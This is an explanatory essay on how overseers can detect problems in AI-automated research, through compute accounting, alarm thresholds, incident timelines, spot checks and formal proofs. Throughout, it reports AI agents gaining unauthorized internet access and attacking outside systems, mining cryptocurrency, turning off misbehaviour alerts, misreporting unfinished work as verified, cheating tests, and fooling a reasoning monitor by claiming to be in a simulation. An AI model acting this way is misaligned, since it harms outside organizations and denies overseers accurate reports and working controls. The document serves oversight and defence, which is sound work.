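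An index built from hundreds of tests can also hide a jump in the few skills that matter most for AI research. METR judged that Mythos 5.1's result in the training contest was consistent with an above-trend increase in specific research abilities, even though the index showed no new bend. It also found the model below expert level on tests that need more judgment and open-ended reasoning, and tentatively concluded that the stronger skills were not enough to fully automate AI research. On an Anthropic test that asks models to find the causes of real problems its engineers have solved, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5, although the index ranks it slightly higher. A rising or flat index therefore may not show whether a model has become more useful for research.

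The index's most serious gap is in safety research. Its tests measure abilities such as coding and mathematics, which a faulty safety experiment usually does not change. If an agent reports that a monitor catches 99% of attempted sabotage when the real figure is 60%, the next model will still write code just as well. A serious mistake in capabilities research tends to lower a score that many people are watching, but a mistake in safety research can make the results look better, so people have little reason to investigate.

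A model can make such mistakes without malice. In a sample of 886 ordinary internal uses of Mythos 5, Anthropic found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as done or checked when it was not. In one case, the model said it had verified a revenue report from end to end, but the report failed as soon as the user ran it. Errors in a safety evaluation may never cause such a visible failure, and they could end up in the argument for releasing a model.

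A model that deliberately did badly on tests would hide a jump altogether. Anthropic's own risk assessments also show that the index is of little use for judging danger. In its August 2026 risk report, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, even though it saw no further bend in the index.

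## Unusual resource use and unauthorized actions

The misbehavior that led Anthropic to raise its risk estimate showed up in records of what the models had done, such as which outside computers they had contacted and how long they had kept going. Nothing in the test scores had pointed to it beforehand. Companies keep records like these mainly for security and billing, and an overseer can read many of them without understanding the research. Similarly, an auditor who finds an unapproved payment can ask who sent it without understanding the bank's investments.

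### Keeping accounts

Resource accounting means recording who uses a company's resources and comparing the total with what somebody approved. In an AI research program, the main items are compute (time on the processors that train and run models), storage, network traffic and the number of agents running. Every entry needs an owner and a purpose, because an overseer can learn very little from a total alone.

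Suppose a company has 10,000 processors, so it can use 240,000 processor-hours a day. Approved jobs account for 216,000 of them, and the machines log another 20,400 as idle. That leaves 3,600 hours unaccounted for, the equivalent of 150 processors running all day. The gap may come from sloppy bookkeeping or from something running without approval, and the overseer needs only subtraction to know that she should ask about it.

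This works only if agents cannot alter the records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's agents could read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems, including credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool. A data center's electricity meter would be harder for an agent to change than the readings of the machine it is working on. The subtraction also misses an agent that misuses its approved allowance, for example by running the wrong experiment, because its recorded use still matches what was approved.

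*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed a check of this kind as one of four minimum safeguards, after a two-day workshop with 20 experts. AI developers would need robust tools for detecting internal agents that egregiously misuse compute, for instance by starting training runs without permission or by using a lot of compute to find ways to subvert safety measures. The tools could include monitoring and a compute limit for each experiment. Developers would also need a plan for restricting agents' access when something looks suspicious and, if necessary, shutting them down. The tools and the plan would have to withstand agents that try to defeat them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

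Clymer and colleagues set the deadline for these tools at the point when agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. They define this as when a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its researchers and engineers. Nobody can measure that without trying it, so an overseer would have to rely on estimates. Clymer and colleagues say they mean the threshold as a communication tool, not a trigger for action.

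Clymer and colleagues also propose a safeguard that developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems. An overseer who cannot follow the research has already lost part of that safeguard, so the compute check matters more to her than it does in the paper. But the check is designed to catch large-scale misuse. Clymer and colleagues also worry about agents that falsify the results of safety experiments, which an agent could do without using any extra compute.

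### What counts as normal

Some quantities are normally zero, so any departure is clear without statistics. For example, if a test is supposed to run without internet access, even one outside connection is abnormal.

Compute is harder to monitor because legitimate research uses a lot of it, and unevenly. A company can set a compute limit for each task in advance and flag anything above it, but researchers often don't know what a new experiment will need, so they have a reason to ask for too much. The company can instead compare each job with similar past jobs. A common rule flags any reading more than three standard deviations above the average (the standard deviation measures how far readings typically stray from their average). If the readings follow a bell curve, this rule will flag about 0.13% of harmless ones. In practice, a few big experiments use far more compute than the rest, so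 the share of false alarms will probably be higher.

An average of recent use can also drift. Suppose a group of agents uses 3% more compute every day. Each day's use is only about 12% above the previous week's average, which hardly looks unusual, but daily use doubles in 24 days. Agents' behavior can change gradually too. OpenAI later studied a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), forbidden messages between agents and attempts to probe the limits of their environment became more frequent as training went on. An overseer should therefore compare today's figures with a fixed starting point as well as with last week's average.

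How steadily a program uses its processors can matter as much as how heavily it uses them. Criminals sometimes take over other people's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, and *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) proposes catching them using the standard deviation of processor use, together with other measures. A mining program presumably keeps a processor almost constantly busy, with readings such as 97%, 99%, 98% and 98%, which have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Someone editing video might produce 20%, 90%, 55% and 35%, with a standard deviation of 26 points. Training an AI model also keeps processors constantly busy, so steady use is much less suspicious in an AI company's data centers than on a home computer.

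According to reports, ROME, an agent developed by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, used processors to mine cryptocurrency without being asked, and security alerts were the first sign. Security staff who see such an alert may well suspect an outside intruder, so they need a quick way to find out which agents were running at the time.

### Thirty alarms a day

If a monitor flags 0.1% of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 internal agents each day, it raises about 30 alarms. If it watches compute, storage, traffic and the number of agents separately, with the same error rate for each, it could raise as many as 120 a day.

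Suppose one agent in 100,000 is seriously misusing its resources on any given day, and the monitor catches 80% of these cases. It then finds a real case about every four days, and only one alarm in 125 is real.

An overseer cannot halt a whole program 30 times a day, but she can stop the agent that set off the alarm. By the rule for when to halt, stopping it is worthwhile if letting real misuse continue is more than 124 times as bad as stopping a harmless agent. That condition is easy to meet when a stop loses half an hour of one agent's work.

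OpenAI now has a similar rule for the most severe alerts. People on call must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue. Handling 30 alarms a day this way would take up to 15 hours of staff time, which a small team on rotation could manage. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, describes a system that can also stop a conversation when it finds a possible problem, and warns that a flag only means that somebody should review the agent's actions.

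The number of alarms can also be a signal about the whole program. If the 30 daily false alarms are independent of one another, a day with 50 or more should come about once in five years. A group of agents misbehaving together would push the count up quickly, but so would a faulty software update that makes a hundred harmless agents behave oddly at once. An overseer who halts on a high count will therefore sometimes halt for a bug, though she would halt rarely.

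Anthropic's real numbers are larger than those in the example. The blocking rate it reported for August comes to almost 700 blocks a day, and an AI reviewer discards 1,999 of every 2,000 flagged transcripts before staff read any. One of Anthropic's own incidents showed that such a reviewer can make serious mistakes.

### The weeks before July 19

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI dates the first forbidden message between agents to May 12, during a training run. Staff and security tools detected signs of trouble several times before the company stopped the test on July 19.

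| Date | Sign | What happened next | Days before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board that the agents had improvised, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what this meant | About 50 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff traced it to agents and let the test continue | 22 |
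| July 4 | Heavy use by agents crashed an internal software service | The security team rebuilt the service and the tests resumed | 15 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until July 20 | 3 |
| July 19 | An alert reported unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the test | 0 |

The outage was the clearest sign of unusual resource use, and people could notice it without a monitor. It also effectively halted the tests by accident, since they resumed only after the security team had rebuilt the service and removed exposed credentials. But the tests could resume once the service was safe, even though the people in charge did not yet understand what the agents had been doing with it. Agents were exchanging messages again by July 8, when OpenAI finished the rebuild.

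Different people held different parts of the evidence. Suppose each of the three signs up to July 4 was only twice as likely if something was seriously wrong as if nothing was. With a base rate of 2%, any one of them raises the probability of a fault to about 4%, just under the 5% threshold for halting in the earlier example. Someone who knew of all three and could treat them as independent would put it at 14%. A company therefore needs one person or team to receive every warning, including those that seem too minor to act on.

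OpenAI says that its present system for monitoring models' written reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company improved that system after the incident specifically to catch the kinds of behavior involved, so this is little evidence of how well it would catch a new kind. OpenAI's monitors in July covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these tests. The company said it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was its training runs and the internal use of its best models.

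Overseers might have known where to look from a record of the agents' effort, without reading their reasoning. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from those 198. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved. OpenAI also found that the agents behind most of the activity were using an extraordinary amount of reasoning effort. An overseer could require a company to stop any agent that uses far more effort than usual on a task that no model has ever solved.

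The rule would hinder research, though, because an agent about to solve an open problem also spends a long time on something no model has done before. Companies run these agents partly in the hope that one will succeed. A company could instead review such an agent at fixed intervals and let it continue if it has stayed within its permissions.

### Anthropic's search through its own records

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases of its own. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and on July 30 reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. An outside partner had built the tests, which had a live internet connection because of a configuration mistake.

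The search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August, in another set of tests with internet access, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with traces of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

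The four incidents consisted of seven test runs, so about one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts belonged to a serious incident. The first scan was still useful because it cut the amount to review by a factor of about 52. Finding all four known cases is modest evidence that the search is thorough. A search that catches only half of such cases would find all four about 6% of the time, and more often if the cases resemble one another. These do, since they all came from tests built by the same partner.

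Each of the seven runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. An alarm within 15 minutes could have prevented more than 97% of even the shortest run, but a review the next day would have come too late for that run. Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of its test transcripts afterward, and it wrote that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. OpenAI had the same gap in the same month. Both companies had monitored ordinary internal use more closely than evaluations, so an overseer could not have relied on one company's checks to catch what the other's missed.

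Anthropic also tested which monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied closely. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught such behavior reliably. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterward missed the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had claimed in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this claim. A network log records that the machine contacted a real address regardless of what the model believed or claimed, but it takes a further check to tell whether the contact did any harm.

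Months before these incidents, automated monitors had flagged faulty training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practices), but Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives and left those environments in use. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### September 20

OpenAI's monitoring worked much faster in September, when an agent in a training run reached an internet chatbot that it should not have been able to access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and about two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the run by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, OpenAI took about five times as long as allowed.

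The delay after the first signs in May came mostly from people not seeing how serious those signs were. In September the company had the warning but no working stop switch. An overseer can test such a switch without understanding the research by occasionally ordering unannounced stops and timing them.

OpenAI's later review found further cases of the same kind, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian report. The monitor had not always given them the severity OpenAI expected. In some cases an agent had reached the outside world but was assumed not to have, because it failed to get the information it was looking for. This matters to overseers because an agent can break a rule without gaining anything from it.

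By September 25 OpenAI had paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It told reporters that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (AsiaOne, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026) and that it expected to pause again. Outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI has become confident. TechSpot reports a more usable condition, that OpenAI must validate its fixes and finish additional adversarial testing. OpenAI will not resume training the model involved and plans to start a new run instead. After October 21, Vedomosti's *OpenAI начала обучать модели ИИ в офлайн-формате* reported that OpenAI had begun training models offline.

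### The halts of 2026

The table lists these halts and others at the two companies. The delay is the time from the first known sign to the halt, unless noted otherwise.

| Date | Company | What stopped | First sign | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Mythos Preview's training, with three days of it undone | The model wrote notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that had none | Anthropic staff | About three days at most |
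| April | Anthropic | Changes to training environments, for about a month | More faulty environments than reviewers could handle, and accidental training on models' reasoning | Anthropic staff | Unclear |
| By July | OpenAI | Internal access to a long-running model | Unwanted actions during limited use | OpenAI | Unclear |
| July | OpenAI | The cybersecurity test, then reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Forbidden messages and internet access | An internal team | About seven weeks |
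| July–August | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | OpenAI's disclosure | Another company | Six to seven months after the earliest incident |
| August | OpenAI | Astra work outside stricter security | Evidence of possibly critical hacking ability | OpenAI | Unclear |
| 2026 | Anthropic | The start of training for its next base model, for more than a month | No incident, only a concern about theft | Anthropic | None |
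| September | OpenAI | One training run, then most work with its most capable models | An automatic alert | A monitor, then a person | About two and a half hours for the run |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably keep to its authorized scope | OpenAI's internal tests | Before release |

OpenAI trained the long-running model for tasks that take a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its existing tests had not captured these kinds of failures. The company restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring of the model's whole course of action. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision rests on internal tests, which can mislead in either direction.

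Anthropic delayed its next base model as a precaution. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it had wanted stronger safeguards against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In the spring, the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It told teams in advance which strict criteria they had to meet before returning to their previous work.

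Unusually, the April freeze produced a measured base rate of flaws. While changes were frozen, Anthropic reviewed its training environments and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems that ranged from broken tasks to rewards that a model could win by cheating. To see how much such flaws matter, the company trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems, more so than Anthropic's production models did. The base rate covers training environments, not research programs, but a company can only measure it by pausing to review them.

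### Did anyone need to follow the research?

No halt in the table required anyone to judge whether a research result was right. Staff noticed that an agent had done something forbidden, a test score was worrying, or the reviewers had fallen behind. The February rollback and the April freeze come closest to an exception, because someone had to know enough about training to see that a model was learning to please a reviewer who wasn't there, or that an environment rewarded cheating. An overseer without that knowledge would have depended on her engineers to tell her. For the other seven halts, she mainly needed to know what the agents had permission to do.

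This is encouraging, but the table includes only problems that somebody noticed. Break-ins leave traces on other people's computers, and the owners have every reason to complain. If an agent had misreported the result of a safety experiment, its network traffic, compute use and permissions would all have looked normal, and there would probably have been no halt. The nine halts made without any understanding of the research therefore show that understanding is not always necessary, but not how many other halts should have happened.

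Another reason for caution is that most of the incidents came from cybersecurity tests, in which a model is supposed to attack something and works with reduced safeguards. Anthropic notes that these tests reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles, and that companies run them many thousands of times. Ordinary research agents may break rules less often and less visibly.

### Notice from outside

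Only one of the nine halts clearly began with a notice from outside, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. OpenAI's July halt is a partial second case. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days before OpenAI's own alert, but OpenAI made the connection only after that alert.

Outsiders have played a larger part in reporting incidents. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. In September the research organization Transluce said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department said it had found no sign that its website was affected.

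SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had previously received about 20 edits in ten years. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Anyone tracking the number of edits could have seen that something was wrong, even with no knowledge of AI.

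OpenAI's internal reviews also find cases, but slowly. On June 18, one of its agents gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI identified the case 54 days later, on August 11, and informed the Australian government on September 10. By late September, the company had notified dozens of organizations about agents that had bypassed their security controls or had other unwanted effects, and it expected its review to take months.

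A company could shorten these delays by giving outsiders an easy way to ask whether an agent belongs to it. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on July 16, and OpenAI took four more days to connect the attack to its own agents. If victims can send each large developer a list of network addresses and times, and developers have to answer within hours, the first outside report can lead a developer to halt a program that its own alarms have missed. Agents would also have trouble suppressing an outsider's complaint, because it comes from records they may never have touched.

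An overseer inside the company must also ask whether a lack of alarms means that nothing happened. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened or turned off alerts in a system for flagging misbehavior. In the earlier example, an alarm sounds in 60% of faulty weeks and 5% of fault-free weeks, so a week without an alarm lowers the probability of a fault from 2% to about 0.9%. If the alarms are off in half of the faulty weeks, a week without an alarm lowers it only to about 1.5%. A company can check whether its alarms work by sending its monitor harmless imitations of forbidden actions at random times and treating any failure to detect one as an alarm.

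## Spot checks of results

A misreported safety experiment usually won't show up in network logs or compute records, so someone has to examine the result itself. No company has enough specialists to do this for everything its agents produce, but an overseer can order spot checks, in which specialists closely examine a small sample of results, and use their findings to judge the rest.

### What a sample can find

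In October 2026 OpenAI gave mathematicians an unusually large body of AI research to check. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. People need far longer to read the manuscripts, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo found even the 40-page list of summaries overwhelming.

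Suppose that a share *f* of the results is faulty and that specialists check *n* of them at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a sound result, so all *n* land on sound results with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, and

chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 5% of the 722 manuscripts are faulty, 45 checks find a fault with probability 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90%. (The true figure is nearly 91%, because specialists would not pick the same manuscript twice.)

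Specialists also overlook faults. Let the catch rate *c* be the probability that a specialist who examines a faulty result notices the fault. Each check then finds a fault with probability *cf*, so *cf* replaces *f* in the formula. Here is what 45 checks achieve:

| Faulty manuscripts | Chance of finding a fault if *c* = 1 | If *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (5%) | 90% | 68% |
| 7 (1%) | 36% | 20% |
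| 1 | 6% | 3% |

For a given fault rate, the number of checks needed barely depends on the size of the program. If 5% of results are faulty, 45 checks are about as likely to find a fault among 722,000 manuscripts as among 722. This helps an overseer whose agents write thousands of times more than her staff can read, but only with common faults. If a single crucial result is wrong, 45 checks have about a 6% chance of finding it among 722 manuscripts and about one chance in 16,000 among 722,000.

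An overseer should have specialists check each crucial result and use random checks for the rest. She can often identify the crucial results without following the research by asking which ones other results rely on and which ones a decision to release a model depends on. If agents list the crucial results for her, she is trusting their judgment about what matters, so she should compare the list with records of which files and data each result used.

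A sample that turns up no faults is weaker evidence than it looks. If 46 of the 722 manuscripts were faulty, 45 checks that never missed a fault would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. If each check caught a fault only half the time, the chance would be about the same with 93 faulty manuscripts. The overseer also has to choose the sample at random after the agents have finished the work, because agents that knew which results the specialists would examine could take more care over those.

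Mathematicians reading the release instead chose manuscripts that interested them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field. He told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant and only one had a formal proof that a computer could check. His findings cannot safely be generalized to the manuscripts on geometry or computer science.

### The errors that came to light

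OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. A random check of 45 manuscripts would have had about a 6% chance of including the one with the original error and about an 18% chance of including at least one of the three. However, a specialist who read only one of the dependent papers might have accepted the construction without checking it.

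OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, so it had changed or withdrawn 17 of the 722, or 2.4%, almost at once. The true share of faulty manuscripts may be higher, because this counts only faults found by then. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits experts. This matters to an overseer because only the first account shows that the company's own checks work.

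The blogger Zvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, argues that the model's verification must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and had found few. This is reasonable for the famous results, which attract the most hostile readers. It is weaker for less famous results, some of which few people can read. One mathematician reported that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favorite problems. The argument does not apply to a company's private safety research, which does not have many outsiders hoping to find a mistake.

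Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. The number of failures affects how far the claimed successes can be trusted. If, to use invented figures, the model really solved 350 of 4,000 problems and wrongly believed it had solved 1% of the others, it would claim about 37 false solutions, nearly a tenth of its total. If OpenAI had set it only 400 problems and it had solved the same 350, the same 1% error rate would probably have produced one false solution or none. An overseer who sees only the claimed solutions cannot tell which case applies.

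### Proofs that a computer can check

An overseer can check some results without understanding how the agent reached them. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write a theorem and its proof as code. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the steps before it. The kernel can check a proof that no person could follow as easily as a familiar one. The overseer has to make sure that the code adds no axioms of its own and does not use the keyword *sorry*, which lets a programmer leave a gap to fill in later, but she can have a computer search for both.

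By late November, according to Infobae, about 42% of the main results had a formal proof. Zvi notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts had none. An overseer can therefore send her specialists to the manuscripts without formal proofs. If 42% of all the manuscripts had formal proofs and the 36 faults in the earlier example were all among the other 419, then 45 checks confined to those 419, with a catch rate of one half, would find at least one fault 86% of the time instead of 68%. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

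Lean cannot establish that a formal theorem means what people think it means. Some of its conventions differ from those of ordinary mathematics. For example, if 3 and 5 are natural numbers, Lean computes 3 − 5 as 0. An agent could also state a theorem about all objects that satisfy certain conditions when no object satisfies them, and the kernel would accept a proof of it even though the theorem was useless. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which is still much less work than reading a proof that may run to hundreds of pages.

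Nor can Lean establish that the written paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a deliberately faulty proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The inequality is true, but the proof used the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When asked to turn the argument into Lean, Astra used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Anyone who took the Lean code as a check on the original argument would have wrongly concluded that the argument was sound.

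They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result, its September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow. In one place, OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code needs five, so the code proves something weaker. In another, the code reaches a different bound from the paper's by a different route. When they asked Astra about the relevant passage, it pointed out each mismatch in just over three minutes, but confirming such cases by hand took them a lot of time.

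Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text, but a mathematician can still compare one paper with its code. The mismatch hardly matters if an overseer needs only the theorem, but it matters a great deal if other agents are building on intermediate steps in the paper, because nobody has verified those steps.

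Formal proof also works only for claims that can be stated precisely in mathematics. "This monitor catches 99% of attempted sabotage" is a claim about what happened in an experiment, and the kernel cannot check whether the researchers ran the experiment properly.

### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Most of the computing that trains and runs AI models consists of multiplying large matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two matrices *A* and *B* with *n* rows and *n* columns takes *n*³ multiplications by the ordinary method. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a much cheaper way to check a claimed product *C*:

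1. Pick a column *r* of *n* random zeros and ones.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, and then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r* and compare the two answers.

The answers always match if *C* is correct, and they differ at least half the time if *C* is wrong anywhere. The difference between them is *Dr*, where *D* = *AB* − *C*, and a wrong *C* gives *D* at least one nonzero entry. That entry is multiplied by one entry of *r*, which has two possible values. Whatever the other entries of *r* are, at most one of those values can make the corresponding entry of *Dr* zero.

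For example, take *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose an agent reports a matrix *C* that has 51 instead of 50. The check compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. With *r* = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the check misses the error. With *r* = (0, 1), *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50) and *Cr* is (22, 51), so the check detects it.

Each repetition with a new *r* at least halves the chance of missing an error, so after 20 repetitions that chance is below one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, 20 repetitions take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the full product. Checking 45 of the 100 million entries of *C* at random would almost certainly miss a single wrong one. Freivalds' test solves this problem of the single crucial fault for this one kind of work, because in each repetition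 every column of *C*, and so every possible error, has an even chance of entering the comparison.

The test does not check whether *A* and *B* were the right matrices to multiply. AI training also uses rounded numbers, so a checker has to tolerate small differences and could miss a small deliberate error. The overseer must choose *r* after the agent has handed in *C*, because an agent that knew *r* could construct a wrong answer that passes.

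Some other results are hard to find but easy to check. If an agent claims to have written a faster program, an overseer can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare their outputs and running times. She can require agents to deliver results in an easily checked form whenever one exists, and save her specialists for the rest.

### How many faults specialists miss

For everything else, the value of a spot check depends on the catch rate, and there is little evidence about that rate. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set AI systems ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that leading systems confidently produced proofs of all ten in the organizers' trials, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI, relying on feedback from experts, said that at least six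 of its ten attempts were probably correct. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, one attempt that the company had been confident about turned out to be wrong. So expert feedback can miss a fault in a proof, but one case is too little to estimate how often.

An overseer can estimate how often her specialists catch faults by planting known ones among the results they check. If they find 10 of 20, the best estimate is 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes a similar blind test, in which AI safety researchers would receive faulty outputs without being told. It argues that researchers who miss fairly simple flaws shouldn't be expected to find subtle ones. Its author now doubts that the test would work as designed. As with planted sabotage, a good score on planted faults may not carry over to natural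 ones.

The mathematics release offers a way to measure the catch rate on natural faults. OpenAI says that it will keep adding formal proofs, so specialists could record their verdicts on a random set of unverified manuscripts now, and the overseer could later count how many of the theorems they accepted turned out to be false. This count would miss flawed arguments for true theorems. Bastounis and colleagues found with the faulty factorization that an AI system may quietly repair a bad argument while translating it, so a formal proof does not show that the specialist was right to accept the original.

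### Research without a clear standard

Mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to spot-check, because experts usually come to agree on whether a proof is right. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that much safety research has no comparable standard. They focus on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They call a task crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus even if they can't define one. They worry about fuzzy tasks in which human judgment is systematically wrong.

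One such task is deciding what an experiment shows about a future model. Researchers can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they test something else, such as its honesty in conversation, and then judge how much they can infer from the results. Another task is combining many experiments into a single estimate of the risk when the experiments share assumptions and could all be wrong together. A company could check every experiment, find no errors, and still get this estimate badly wrong, because the mistake isn't in any single experiment.

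People make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers will find it harder to spot errors in AI research:

1. Training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of, which tends to leave the errors that people don't notice.
2. AI systems make mistakes that a person wouldn't make and so wouldn't look for. An agent might name a file *scheming_test.py*, which tells the model under test what the researchers are looking for.
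3. Agents with the same training tend to make related mistakes.
4. A safety assessment may rest on far more AI-written papers than people would have produced, with connections between them that are hard to trace.
5. Some arguments may be beyond human understanding.

The first reason weakens spot checks the most. Suppose that 10% of results are faulty and reviewers catch 80% of those faults, so they find faults in 8% of the results they check. The company then trains the agents until reviewers find nothing. If the training removed every fault that reviewers could catch, 2% of results would still be faulty. If half of the catchable faults instead became too hard for reviewers to see, 6% would be. Reviewers would find nothing in either case, even with larger samples, because they could not catch any of the remaining faults.

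Bowkis and colleagues give more evidence that AI systems make many errors than that those errors are hard to catch. When researchers gave models coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Those cases were caught, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are easy to spot. They expect this to change as agents take on harder work, which is plausible but untested. They also note that science usually corrects its mistakes through further work, as physicists did when they abandoned the aether, the medium light was thought to travel through. But a company that wrongly concludes a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

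There is some evidence on the other side. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that AI agents could reduce ten kinds of misbehavior that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. The paper cautions that this may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and it did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. The results suggest that an overseer can judge safety research by its outcomes when there is a good way to measure them, but they leave open what to do when there isn't.

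### Checking the work and checking how it was made

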